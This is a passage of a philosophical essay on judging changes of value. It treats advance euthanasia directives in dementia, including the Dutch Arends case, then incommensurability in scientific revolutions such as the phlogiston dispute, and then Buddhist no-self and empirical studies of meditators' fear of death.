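When someone has dementia, others have to act even if they cannot settle these questions. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She opened her mystery novel at random pages and kept painting nearly the same picture, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

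Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to withhold the antibiotics. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo has an experiential interest in more afternoons of painting. But she may have had a critical interest in not ending her life in a state of dependence that she thought degrading, and Dworkin held that she would still have this interest after she could no longer think about it.

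Dworkin also argued from autonomy. He thought that we respect people's choices, even foolish ones, because this lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack that authority. The wishes she expressed when she could do it therefore still stand. Dworkin allowed that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but he thought that doing so would violate her autonomy.

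Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that people may know little about life with dementia when they write their directives, and can't revise them once they have dementia and find out what it is like. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take things as they come. Margo can enjoy being alive, but she can't understand or care about the critical interests that her death would serve. Dresser thought the state should be able to protect patients like Margo.

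The evidence that healthy people overestimate the misery of illness supports Dresser's point about information. But it doesn't apply to someone who correctly predicted that she would be cheerful and still did not want that life. Dworkin's position is strongest for a person like this, because her objection didn't depend on expecting to suffer.

Dresser has also drawn on Parfit to question why the woman who signed the directive should decide the fate of a patient who has almost no psychological connection to her. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 that brain damage severe enough to end one person's existence would usually leave no new person in her place. That may be true of patients in the last stages of the disease, but Margo still reads, paints and welcomes visitors. It seems more natural to say, in Chan's terms, that she is the same being but has lost much of her practical identity.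 On that view, her pleasures matter for her own sake, and the directive is still about her.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska challenged an assumption of Dworkin's by arguing that a person can value something without being able to survey her life as a whole. To value an activity, in Jaworska's sense, is to think it worth caring about, so that losing interest in it would seem a mistake. Someone can want another biscuit without thinking this. One of her examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who was proud to take part in a psychologist's research project and thought it far more worthwhile than the games at his day centre.

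If Jaworska is right, many patients in the early and middle stages of dementia still have critical interests and some capacity for autonomy, even if they need other people's help to act on their values. Doctors then can't treat the advance directive as the only statement of what such a patient cares about. They would have to find out whether Margo thinks her painting is worth doing or only enjoys it. This is hard to find out from someone who forgets the question. Jaworska's argument also gives less guidance once a patient can no longer value anything.

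### The Dutch case

Dutch law allows doctors to perform euthanasia if they meet six conditions, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement and that the request is voluntary and carefully considered. A written directive can replace a current request once the patient can no longer make one.

*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* describes the case that tested this provision. The patient, called Mrs Cornel in the article, had seen her mother spend twelve years in a nursing home with Alzheimer's disease, which also killed two of her brothers. When doctors diagnosed her with it, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home and could no longer live with her husband. She confirmed it a year before she died, but the later version also referred to her choosing the moment herself.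 In the nursing home, she sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said it was too soon.

In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of Mrs Cornel, who was 74. By then Mrs Cornel did not seem to understand what was about to happen. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. When Mrs Cornel stirred and tried to get up during the procedure, family members held her still.

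*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) reports that a review committee and a medical disciplinary court both criticised Arends. They were mainly concerned about the wording of the directive, but they also objected that she had not discussed the euthanasia with her patient or obtained spoken confirmation. Prosecutors then charged her, and a district court acquitted her in September 2019.

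The Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in April 2020. It ruled that a doctor may follow an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express a wish, provided that the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met. If the request is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of the patient's intentions. The doctor must also watch for words or behaviour suggesting that the patient's condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

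The ruling gives the earlier standpoint less weight than Dworkin would. A directive can replace the spoken request, but the patient must still be suffering unbearably, so Dutch law would not let a doctor end the life of a patient as contented as Margo. Doctors still have to judge whether a confused patient meets that condition. They rely on her present state if they count her distress and fear, and on her earlier values if they count the indignity she once dreaded and no longer notices.

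The decision settled a conflict between the law and medical guidance. *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia* explains that the Royal Dutch Medical Association had advised in 2010 and 2012 that doctors could not meet the legal conditions without communicating directly with the patient. After the ruling, the review committees revised their code so that a doctor no longer has to agree the time or manner of death with a patient who cannot understand, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to become agitated. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, notes that the medical association strongly recommends consulting a second independent doctor with expertise in dementia, though the law does not require it.

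People still disagree about how much discretion doctors should have. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, published in June 2026, examined fourteen cases of euthanasia based on directives. The doctors tried to reconcile what the patient had written with what she now expressed and how much she visibly suffered, and they looked for agreement among the people involved. Since every case ended in euthanasia, the study cannot show how often doctors refuse because a patient seems content.

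Such cases are a small part of Dutch practice. *Organ donation after euthanasia in a patient living with dementia* reports 209 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2021, up from five in 2005. But most of these patients receive euthanasia while they can still confirm the request. Only three of the 169 cases in 2017 involved advanced dementia, according to *Bioethical implications of end-of-life decision-making in patients with dementia*. Choosing early avoids a conflict between the two standpoints, but the patient may give up months or years she would have enjoyed.

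### Forgetting a value and rejecting it

A mother who no longer wants her old career can usually say why she once wanted it and what she has learned since. She can also release her partner from his promise to hold her to it. A patient with advanced dementia often can no longer understand her advance directive, so her silence about it does not mean that she has reconsidered. She may have found that days in a nursing home can be pleasant, which she could not have known beforehand, but she can't weigh this against her former reasons for refusing that life.

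The usual reason for trusting the later self, that she has lived both ways and can compare them, does not apply to Margo. The strongest reason to side with her later self is that she is enjoying her life now, which would matter even if she had never signed anything and had no opinion about how her life should end.

Margo's case also gives some support to the earlier standpoint. A competent adult's old wishes normally stop counting when she gives them up, and Parfit's wish to be a poet seems to have stopped counting even though it only faded. But Parfit could still think about poetry and decide whether to take it up again, while Margo cannot take up or reject what she once wanted. The fact that she no longer wants it is therefore much weaker evidence that other people may ignore it.

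## Whether standards can be compared across a scientific revolution

Unlike Margo, who cannot explain why she no longer holds the views in her directive, scientists who abandon a theory usually can explain why. Many have published their reasons, and so have colleagues who kept the old theory. Scientific revolutions are therefore some of the best-documented cases of people judging a change that also altered the standards they judged by.

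Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a field normally share a framework, which he called a paradigm. It includes their concepts, their sense of which problems are worth solving and their standards for a good solution. In a revolution they replace one paradigm with another, and each side tends to defend its paradigm by that paradigm's own standards. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no shared, neutral standard for fully measuring both.

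The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. But we can still tell that the diagonal is longer, about 1.41 times the length of the side. Two things can therefore lack a common unit and still allow some comparison.

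### Different meanings and different standards

Kuhn's original idea combined several claims, which are listed separately in PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research. One is about meaning. Followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy and followers of Copernicus could both use the word "planet" and mean different things by it. For Ptolemy's followers, a planet was a body that wandered among the stars, so they counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the Sun.

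Howard Sankey and other philosophers discussed by McDowell (2025) think they can solve this problem with a causal theory of reference. On this theory, a word refers to whatever its users were in contact with when they introduced it. The chemist Joseph Priestley, for instance, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. On the causal theory, he was still talking about oxygen, since that was the gas he had collected.

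A second claim is about standards. Two chemists may agree about which gas is in the flask but disagree about what a good theory of it should explain. Personal changes can raise either the problem of meaning or the problem of standards. The vampires raise the first when they say that a human cannot understand their life. The second arises between a mother and her child-free friend, who both know what a free weekend is but disagree mainly about how much it matters.

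Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice between theories to mob psychology. He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) by listing five standards that scientists share. A good theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. Kuhn argued that these standards guide scientists without dictating a choice, because each is imprecise and they often conflict.

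Copernicus's astronomy shows that standards can conflict and that a single standard can be interpreted in different ways. His system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanation of why stones fall required a stationary Earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if it meant using fewer circles to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, since he needed one per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But if it meant less work to calculate a planet's position, the two systems were about equal.

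Scientists can therefore share every standard and still reasonably choose different theories. Kuhn thought historians could find people who resisted a new theory for unreasonably long, but no point at which resistance became unscientific. Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* that Kuhn accepted that some sceptics may never be persuaded.

### Phlogiston and the likeness of metals

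Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals and everything that burns contain phlogiston. They thought that a metal heated in air turned into a powder, which they called a calx, because it lost its phlogiston. Smelting an ore with charcoal, in their view, produced a metal by putting the phlogiston back. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals would contain phlogiston and the ores would lack it.

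Antoine Lavoisier reversed the account, treating the calx as the compound and the metal as the simpler substance. In his chemistry, a heated metal combines with oxygen from the air, which accounts exactly for the weight it gains. In modern figures, 64 grams of copper take up 16 grams of oxygen to become about 80 grams of black calx. Kuhn says that phlogiston chemists had scarcely tried to explain such weights. But Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element, so he could not explain the likeness among metals by a common ingredient, and later chemists largely stopped asking why metals are alike.

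Suppose the two sides agree on how well each theory does on each question, with these invented scores out of 10.

| | Weights in reactions | Likeness of metals |
|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston chemistry | 2 | 8 |
| Oxygen chemistry | 9 | 1 |

A chemist who gives the first question a weight of 30 per cent will score phlogiston at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 and oxygen at 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4. Another, who gives it 80 per cent, will score phlogiston at 3.2 and oxygen at 7.4. Both calculate correctly from the same table, and each finds his own theory well ahead. They are like two friends who agree about all the ratings in Pettigrew's formula but not about the weights.

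Once chemists no longer think the similarity of metals needs explaining, they drop the second column and oxygen wins by 9 to 2. They have lost an explanation that used to score 8, but their new accounts don't record the loss. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston* quotes Kuhn's remark that Lavoisier's reform ended by "depriving chemistry of some actual and much potential explanatory power".

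A mother may undergo a similar loss if she used to value long stretches of solitude but no longer considers them when she judges how her life is going. She may still remember them and understand why she enjoyed them, just as a chemist in 1820 could have recited the phlogiston explanation perfectly and still thought the question it answered was not worth asking.

Phlogiston chemistry had several versions, though the table treats it as a single theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman, who compare the rival theories as they stood in 1790 and 1791, point out that chemists who claimed to defend the standard doctrine often changed it. Pierre-Joseph Macquer identified phlogiston with the matter of light, and Henry Cavendish held that calces, like metals, contain phlogiston. In Cavendish's version, the presence of phlogiston cannot by itself explain how metals differ from calces, so the 8 may be too high.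 The size of the loss depends on which version of the old theory we compare with the new one.

### Whether chemistry lost anything

Chemistry lost an explanation of why metals resemble one another when it abandoned phlogiston, even though phlogiston does not exist. The resemblance is real, and physicists eventually explained many of the shared properties by electrons that move freely through the metal. The forum post *Lost in Innovation* presents this as confirming a prediction of phlogiston chemistry. That overstates the connection, since no phlogiston chemist could have predicted electrons, but a metal does give up electrons when it combines with oxygen, somewhat as it was supposed to give up phlogiston. The post also quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that the phlogiston chemists failed because of the mechanism they had added to their idea.

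Chemists were therefore right to give up the old answer, but if they concluded that there had been nothing to explain, they were mistaken. For about a century they lacked a good question, and they could not have discovered this using only the standards they had at the time.

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang uses the episode to argue that when philosophers cannot make sense of a historical change, historians may have described it wrongly. He distinguishes a tradition in which chemists explained a substance's properties by principles, ingredients such as phlogiston that give their character to whatever contains them, from one in which chemists tried to identify a substance's components. According to Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, Chang thinks that science progresses better when a discipline maintains several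 incommensurable systems. On this view, the loss was real, and chemists could have avoided it by keeping both traditions.

Klein (2014) disputes the history, arguing that phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier shared a view of chemical substances, a way of explaining their transformations and a set of quantitative methods, all established decades before the 1770s. If so, the two sides did not belong to separate traditions and had more common ground for settling their dispute than Chang allows. Jacoby, in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, thinks this exchange has neglected readings more committed to realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is.

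*The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston* argues that Kuhn loss marks the passage from early natural philosophy to a proper paradigm, and does not occur in revolutions within mature science. That would make Kuhn loss a poor guide to modern physics. This limit matters less for a change of values, because a person's values are seldom as well organised as a mature science.

Chang's remedy also works better for a discipline than for one person. Different chemists can work in different systems, but a woman cannot be both childless and a mother. Her friends can preserve some of the variety. A childless friend of the same age still knows how much she herself values solitude, and might remind the mother of a question the mother has stopped asking.

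### Changing one thing at a time

If theories, methods and aims all changed together in a revolution, scientists could justify the changes only by the new methods and aims, which would be circular. Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists usually change one of these at a time and can judge the change by the ones they have kept. The *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* praises his criticisms of Kuhn on this point.

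Drug trials show how new facts can change a method while its aim stays the same. Doctors who wanted to know which drugs work once compared treated patients with untreated ones. They then learned that patients often improve because they believe they are receiving treatment. The old method was therefore faulty by the aim they already had, so they began to give the second group dummy pills. When they learned that a doctor's expectations can also affect the results, they hid from the doctors which patients were getting the drug.

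Aims can change too. Laudan thought scientists could criticise an aim because nobody can achieve it, or because it conflicts with the work they actually admire. A historian who looked only at the beginning and end of a long series of such changes might think everything had changed at once.

Many personal changes also happen piecemeal. After giving birth, a woman may find that she likes the company of a small child more than she expected. She rearranges her week to get more of it, and a year later she no longer wants promotion. She can judge each change by the values it leaves unchanged. Laudan's account explains how each change can be reasonable without circular argument. But like Ullmann-Margalit's academic, she might have rejected at the start the values she ended up with. The account also does not cover a vampire bite that changes everything at once.

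### Absurd beforehand and reasonable afterwards

Bas van Fraassen took the sudden cases more seriously. Before a revolution, a scientist may find the new view absurd, as many astronomers found the idea of a moving Earth. She could not calculate from her present beliefs and aims that she should adopt it, yet her successors will say that she would have been right to do so. According to the Notre Dame review of his book *The Empirical Stance*, van Fraassen concluded that something must change the starting points of her reasoning, which he called emotion, following Jean-Paul Sartre.

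Van Fraassen used the word very broadly, as he explains in his *Précis* of the book. The convert breaks her earlier commitment to a way of forming beliefs, and no reasoning that honoured the commitment could have justified breaking it. Afterwards, she endorses the change. Van Fraassen asks how she can show that her new views are the rightful successors of the old ones.

The reviewer complains that van Fraassen never properly explains what part emotion should play in the search for knowledge. *Being Moved by a Way the World is Not* concentrates on the period before the change and notes that van Fraassen asked only how someone could rationally come to *entertain* a view she calls absurd, which is much less than believing it. A sceptical astronomer could work out what a moving Earth would explain while still doubting that it moves, somewhat as Callard's student listens to music she does not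 yet enjoy.

Approving of a change afterward is too easy a test by itself, since the vampires and the man who took the murder pill can pass it. Van Fraassen's account has to require more than the convert's approval if it is to distinguish good conversions from bad ones.

### The transition argument

Alasdair MacIntyre had proposed a stricter test in 1977. His essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* begins with everyday shocks. A man who thought his employers valued him is suddenly fired. Another is rejected by a club whose members he believed were close friends. Each needs a new account of what was going on that also explains how he misread it. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes the essay's literary example, Hamlet, who returns to the Danish court and must work out what has happened there. MacIntyre thought scientists in a crisis need the same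 kind of account.

Charles Taylor (1989), in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, developed this into several forms of argument. The main one, usually called the transition argument, has three steps:

1. The earlier view fails at something, by a standard that its own supporters accept.
2. The later view explains why it failed.
3. The earlier view cannot explain the later one's difficulties or successes in the same way.

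If all three hold, moving from the earlier view to the later one is a gain, and moving back would be a loss.

Taylor's example is the theory of motion. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves unless something moves it, so they had to explain what keeps a stone moving after it leaves the hand. Philosophers at Padua searched for something that went on pushing it. In theories based on inertia, continued motion doesn't need a cause. This removed the puzzle and explained why the search had failed. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of where Galileo had gone wrong.

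The argument shows only that a later view is better than an earlier one, and some third view may turn out better than both. Taylor quotes MacIntyre's view that people can claim at most to have "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

Taylor adds a second form for cases in which the earlier view did not fail by its own standards. Many natural philosophers before Galileo wanted to understand the world as a meaningful order and find their proper place in it, so they did not care whether their science helped anyone build machines. But they knew that understanding a thing often makes people better at using it, although they thought this kind of skill would never amount to much. They therefore could not dismiss or explain the great practical success of the new science.

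In a third form, the change is itself the correction of an error. Taylor describes Joe, who resents Anne and is therefore unsure whether he loves her. Joe assumes, without noticing, that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises that the two feelings are compatible, he becomes confident that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

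### A bigot changes his mind

We can test the main form with the case of a bigot who takes a job alongside people he despises. Suppose he believes that members of their group are lazy and dishonest, and that honest, hard-working people deserve respect.

The first step is to find a failure he can recognise. After a year, three colleagues from the group have covered his shifts, and one has returned money he overpaid her. They deserve respect by his own standard. He has been calling each of them an exception, but every other member of the group he gets to know also turns out to be one.

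Next, a defender of the tolerant view has to explain this failure. Before he took the job, he had met hardly any members of the group and had learned about them from people who disliked them. This explains why he held his original belief and why he keeps having to make exceptions.

The last step is to try the explanation in reverse. Someone who still held his old view could say that working together had made him sentimental. This might explain why he likes his colleagues, but it doesn't explain why one of them returned the money. The change is therefore a gain by a standard he held all along. When he was deciding whether to take the job, his values at the time seemed to give him a reason to refuse it. If he had known how it would turn out, his respect for honesty would have given him a reason to take it.

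Taylor thinks that we can use reason in this way to argue against many terrible moral views. He observes that people who tried to justify mass murder, such as the Nazis, did not usually reject the ban on killing. They made excuses, for instance that their victims were not fully human or were a mortal danger, and we can refute such claims.

Taylor also discusses the public torture of criminals in eighteenth-century Europe. People already thought pain was bad, but they also thought a punishment had to undo the crime and restore an order that the crime had disturbed. Once they stopped believing in that order, they lost a reason for disregarding the pain. Taylor acknowledges that there were other causes, some of them perhaps sinister.

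In both cases, a factual belief supported the old attitude. If a bigot feels contempt without any such belief, a colleague's honesty will not count against his attitude. He might still change in the third way, by facing an assumption he cannot defend. Taylor's example is Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. Pete gives up his vague belief that the eldest child is owed more as soon as he recognises that he holds it.

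### Where the argument does not settle the matter

After adopting a new view, people may see failures in the old one that weren't there, then credit the new view with explaining them. Kuhn, in a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* called "The Invisibility of Revolutions", argued that textbooks written after a revolution make earlier scientists look as if they had been working on the new theory's problems. People can revise their own histories in the same way. A cult recruit may sincerely remember always having felt empty, though he never complained of it before he joined.

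Pete's story carries this risk too. In Taylor's telling, Pete's parents described him to a social worker as feeling cheated of his rights, and he now describes himself the same way. His parents may have understood him better than he understood himself. But Pete might instead have had a fair complaint and learned to call it a confusion. Evidence from before the change would help decide between these explanations. In Galileo's case, there is such evidence. The Paduan philosophers were struggling with projectiles before anyone had a theory of inertia, so Galileo's supporters did not invent the difficulty.

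Some changes of values do not fix a failure in the earlier values. When Bailey stopped loving rococo art, she did not solve a problem that had troubled her as a child. By his own standards, Gandhi's pacifism has no defect that a taste for murder would explain. The argument therefore gives him no reason to take the pill, however pleased he would be afterwards. It also gives the child-free woman no reason to have a child if her life is going well by her own standards, though motherhood might still be good for her.

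In other cases, each side can explain the other's view about equally well. Parfit's Russian landowner can say that his younger self had never run an estate and knew little about people, while the young socialist can say that wealth gives men reasons to think they deserve it. The young socialist deserves credit for predicting the change, but the landowner could also have predicted that most young idealists grow more cautious, and neither prediction shows who is right about the land. A mother and her child-free friend may be in the same position. The mother says her friend doesn't know what she is missing, and the friend replies that parents talk themselves into approving of what they cannot undo.

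A change of view can be an improvement and still involve a loss. Taylor accepts that people who come to see their own culture as one among many understand the human condition better, but may be less happy and may lose something valuable. Oxygen chemistry explained why earlier chemists had failed to account for weights, but chemists lost their explanation of why metals are alike. Similarly, the former bigot may miss the easy companionship he had with his old friends, even if he was right to change.

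The argument is also less useful to someone who has to choose in advance. Taylor says that if the old and new sciences had been debated on Mount Olympus before either had produced results, neither could have won. The child-free woman has to decide before she has results of her own, but she can examine how other people have changed. If she sometimes finds her life aimless, and several mothers tell her that they once felt the same way and now understand why, she has more to go on than their being glad they had children. She should also ask childless women who overcame the feeling in some other way.

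### Prediction as a partly independent check

Science has an advantage in these disputes because theories have to predict what happens. A chemist devoted to phlogiston could not make a copper calx weigh less than the copper. Kuhn himself thought accuracy was the closest thing to a decisive standard, partly because scientists are so unwilling to give up predictive power. This check is only partly independent of their values, because they must still decide which predictions matter most. It can also be slow, since Copernicus's system did not predict more accurately than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it.

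In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to calling the standards of science values because he thinks the word suggests that scientists choose them freely. When two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but on the traditional distinction he describes, people can hold opposed values without either being mistaken. Kuhn could reply that he did not think scientists may pick any values they like. On the reading in *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* (2019), he took a rational choice to be one based on the values that characterise an activity. On that view, someone who does not care about accuracy is hardly doing science. It is much harder to say which values a person must have to be living a life.

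Predictions can still test beliefs that support a value, as they did for the bigot, who expected his colleagues to cheat him. A woman who wants a child because she expects to be lonely without one can find out whether childless people of her temperament are lonely. But two friends might agree on every prediction about sleep, money, mood and company yet disagree about whether motherhood is worth it.

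Taylor looks for common ground in responses that seem to exist in nearly every culture, such as aversion to pain and a sense that human beings have special importance. People can appeal to these responses when they argue against cruelty or against Gandhi's pill. The two friends probably share them already, so they would need something else to decide how one of them should spend the next twenty years.

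## Meditation and the discovery that there is no self

The two friends disagree about how one of them should spend the next twenty years, but both assume that she will be the same person throughout, and that this gives her a special reason to care how those years go. Buddhist philosophers question this. They hold that no lasting, unified self exists behind a person's changing mental and bodily states, a claim known as no-self. They also think that someone who fully realizes this will care less about her own death, possessions and status. A mother may attribute her change of values to a change in her life, while a Buddhist meditator may attribute hers to discovering something that had always been true.

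### The argument against a self

Buddhist texts sort everything in a person into five groups, called aggregates: body, feeling, perception, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness. Mark Siderits, who reconstructs Buddhist arguments in terms of modern philosophy, sets out one of the main arguments that there is no self in *Buddhism as Philosophy* (2007). A self would be a part of the person that lasts as long as she does. But nothing in the five groups lasts that long. If the groups include every part of a person, then no part of her is a self.

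An opponent can deny that the list is complete. Perhaps the self is whatever observes the five groups, so it never appears among the things observed, just as an eye does not see itself. A Buddhist can reply that we should not believe in an unobserved self unless we need one to explain something, and that one mental state causing another can explain memory, character and choice. Whether it can is still disputed.

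On this argument, persons still exist in an everyday sense. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame, or something apart from them. The king says no each time and concludes that "chariot" is a convenient word for parts arranged in a certain way. Nāgasena says the same of his own name. In Siderits's terms, persons are conventionally real but not ultimately real. It is useful to talk about them, but a complete list of what exists would not need to include them.

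### Accepting the argument and realizing its conclusion

Someone can accept all this and still feel that she has a self. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, point to an early discourse, the Mahāpuṇṇama Sutta, that separates the belief from the feeling. A person gives up the belief when she stops regarding any aggregate as her self, or as something her self owns or lives in. The habit of thinking "I am" and "mine" is more deeply rooted, and ends only when she sees each aggregate as it is: "This is not mine, this I am not, this is not my self." In another discourse, a monk named Khemaka admits that he has lost the belief but not the habit. He compares what remains to the smell of cleaning salts in a washed cloth.

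Parfit came to a similar conclusion about the self without meditating. He argued from imaginary cases that a person's existence consists only in a body, a brain and a series of connected physical and mental events. In *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls of the tunnel disappeared. Other people seemed closer, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs, and his death seemed less bad.

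But Parfit did not expect to lose the old view completely. He compared himself to someone looking down through a window at the top of a skyscraper, who is afraid despite knowing he is safe. He thought he would have to keep going back to the arguments, even though they had changed what he believed and some of what he felt.

Meditation is supposed to change how things seem, which knowledge alone may not do. Two lines of equal length, for example, look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, even after we measure them and find that they are equal. Meditators watch thoughts and sensations arise and pass, thousands of times, until these no longer seem to belong to anyone.

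The discourses describe how this could change what a person cares about. In one, the Buddha asks monks sitting in a grove whether they would think "people are carrying us off" if someone gathered the leaves and branches around them. They would not, because the leaves are not themselves and do not belong to them. He tells them to regard their bodies and feelings in the same way. Concern about status should fade too, since the word for the "I am" habit, usually translated as "conceit", also covers ranking oneself above, below or level with others. Fear of death should fade because no self exists for death to destroy. A person's special concern for her own future also loses its basis if it rested on the thought that the same self will be there to enjoy or suffer it.

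### Losing something that never existed

A woman considering years of intensive meditation might refuse because she expects to lose the self for whom her life matters. People who have made the change often say they lost nothing. One meditator told Lindahl and Britton that seeing her thoughts as "just thoughts arising in this space" brought her immense freedom.

The meditator replies that nothing was lost, because there was never a self to lose. This is a stronger reply than most converts can offer. The vampires say only that they prefer their new life, while the meditator says that the woman's fear is a mistake about what exists, like a child's fear of a monster under the bed. But her reply works only if the experience reveals that there is no self. If people do have selves, the meditator has merely stopped noticing hers, and her calm gives the woman little reason to be less afraid.

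The reply also assumes that the woman used to care about a lasting self. Mark Johnston challenged this in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997), an essay on Parfit. He argued that people's ordinary concern for themselves, their friends and their families does not depend on a theory of the self, so they need not give it up if the theory is false. A woman who fears dying before her daughter grows up is afraid of missing those years with her, and she would miss them whether or not she has a self.

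Her fear may have several parts. The Fear of Personal Death scale, a psychological questionnaire, distinguishes fear of the self's annihilation from fears about one's family, unfinished plans, and punishment in an afterlife. The no-self argument bears directly on the fear of annihilation, but it is much less clear why it should make anyone stop worrying about her children.

Even someone who cared only about a lasting self could lose something by learning that no such self exists. Suppose a man has planned his old age around an inheritance from an uncle, and then learns that the uncle was never rich. He loses his plans and his sense of security, even though he has lost no money. A meditator may likewise lose the comfort of thinking that something in her will stay the same whatever happens.

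### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who deny the self fear death less. They surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7, where a higher number means a stronger belief or fear. They asked 520 people the belief question and 1,585 people the fear questions.

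| | Belief in a core self that stays the same | Fear of self-annihilation |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Scholars' ideal answer | 1.53 | 2.23 |

The monastics denied the self almost as firmly as the scholars thought they should, and 95 per cent said they used the doctrine to cope with the thought of death. Yet they feared annihilation far more than any other group did. Their total score on the scale was much like most other groups', so they did not fear everything about death more. They also believed in an afterlife at least as much as the other religious groups did.

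A second task measured generosity. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and could take a medicine that would give them six more, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. Even if the stranger stood to gain more than five years, 72 per cent of the monastics would keep the medicine, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent of the Hindus and Americans. Nichols and colleagues mention some more charitable explanations, such as that monastics expect to do more good with six months than a random stranger would.

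They suspect, however, that memory preserves the sense of self. When a monk remembers his childhood, he feels that he was there. They find the same thing in Tibetan religious autobiographies. Milarepa, a revered Tibetan master, describes finding his mother's bones in the ruins of their home and writes of his grief as something that happened to *him*. Perhaps the doctrine weakens a monastic's belief that he will survive into another life but not his sense of lasting through this one, in which case death would threaten the only self he still feels he has.

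None of the monastics in the study had meditated for long. Tibetan philosophers distinguish belief in a self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. The results therefore count against the idea that accepting the argument is enough to end the fear of annihilation, but they leave open whether realizing its conclusion would. But if Buddhists treat any meditator who still has this fear as someone who has not yet realized no-self, no survey could count against their claim. They would need to identify the realization in some other way, for instance by how people describe their experience while meditating.

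### What happens to experienced meditators

*Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a review of research on advanced practice, describes a study by Nave and colleagues of 46 people who had meditated for an average of 3,832 hours. After a three-week training course, they described in detail their experience of meditating to dissolve their sense of their own boundaries. They felt better when this sense dissolved than when they maintained it.

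Yair Dor-Ziderman and colleagues then tested how the brain responds to the thought of death in 38 meditators from the same project. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes the test, in which people watch a series of faces while researchers record the brain's automatic response to an unexpected one. When a death-related word is on the screen, most people respond normally to a change in a stranger's face but show no response to a change in their own. The researchers take this to mean that the brain treats death as something that happens to others. In the meditators, the pattern suggested acceptance instead, and those who showed more acceptance tended to have more pleasant experiences of dissolving. Long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, still showed the usual sign of denial.

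These meditators are closer than the monastics to the people the Buddhist texts describe. But nobody assigned them at random to years of practice, and people who are less afraid of death may be more willing to take up a practice that dissolves their sense of self. Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*. *Embracing change*, another study of ayahuasca users, cites it as evidence that mindfulness training lowers self-reported fear of death. The practices were brief, though, so if people became less afraid, it was probably not because they had realized no-self.

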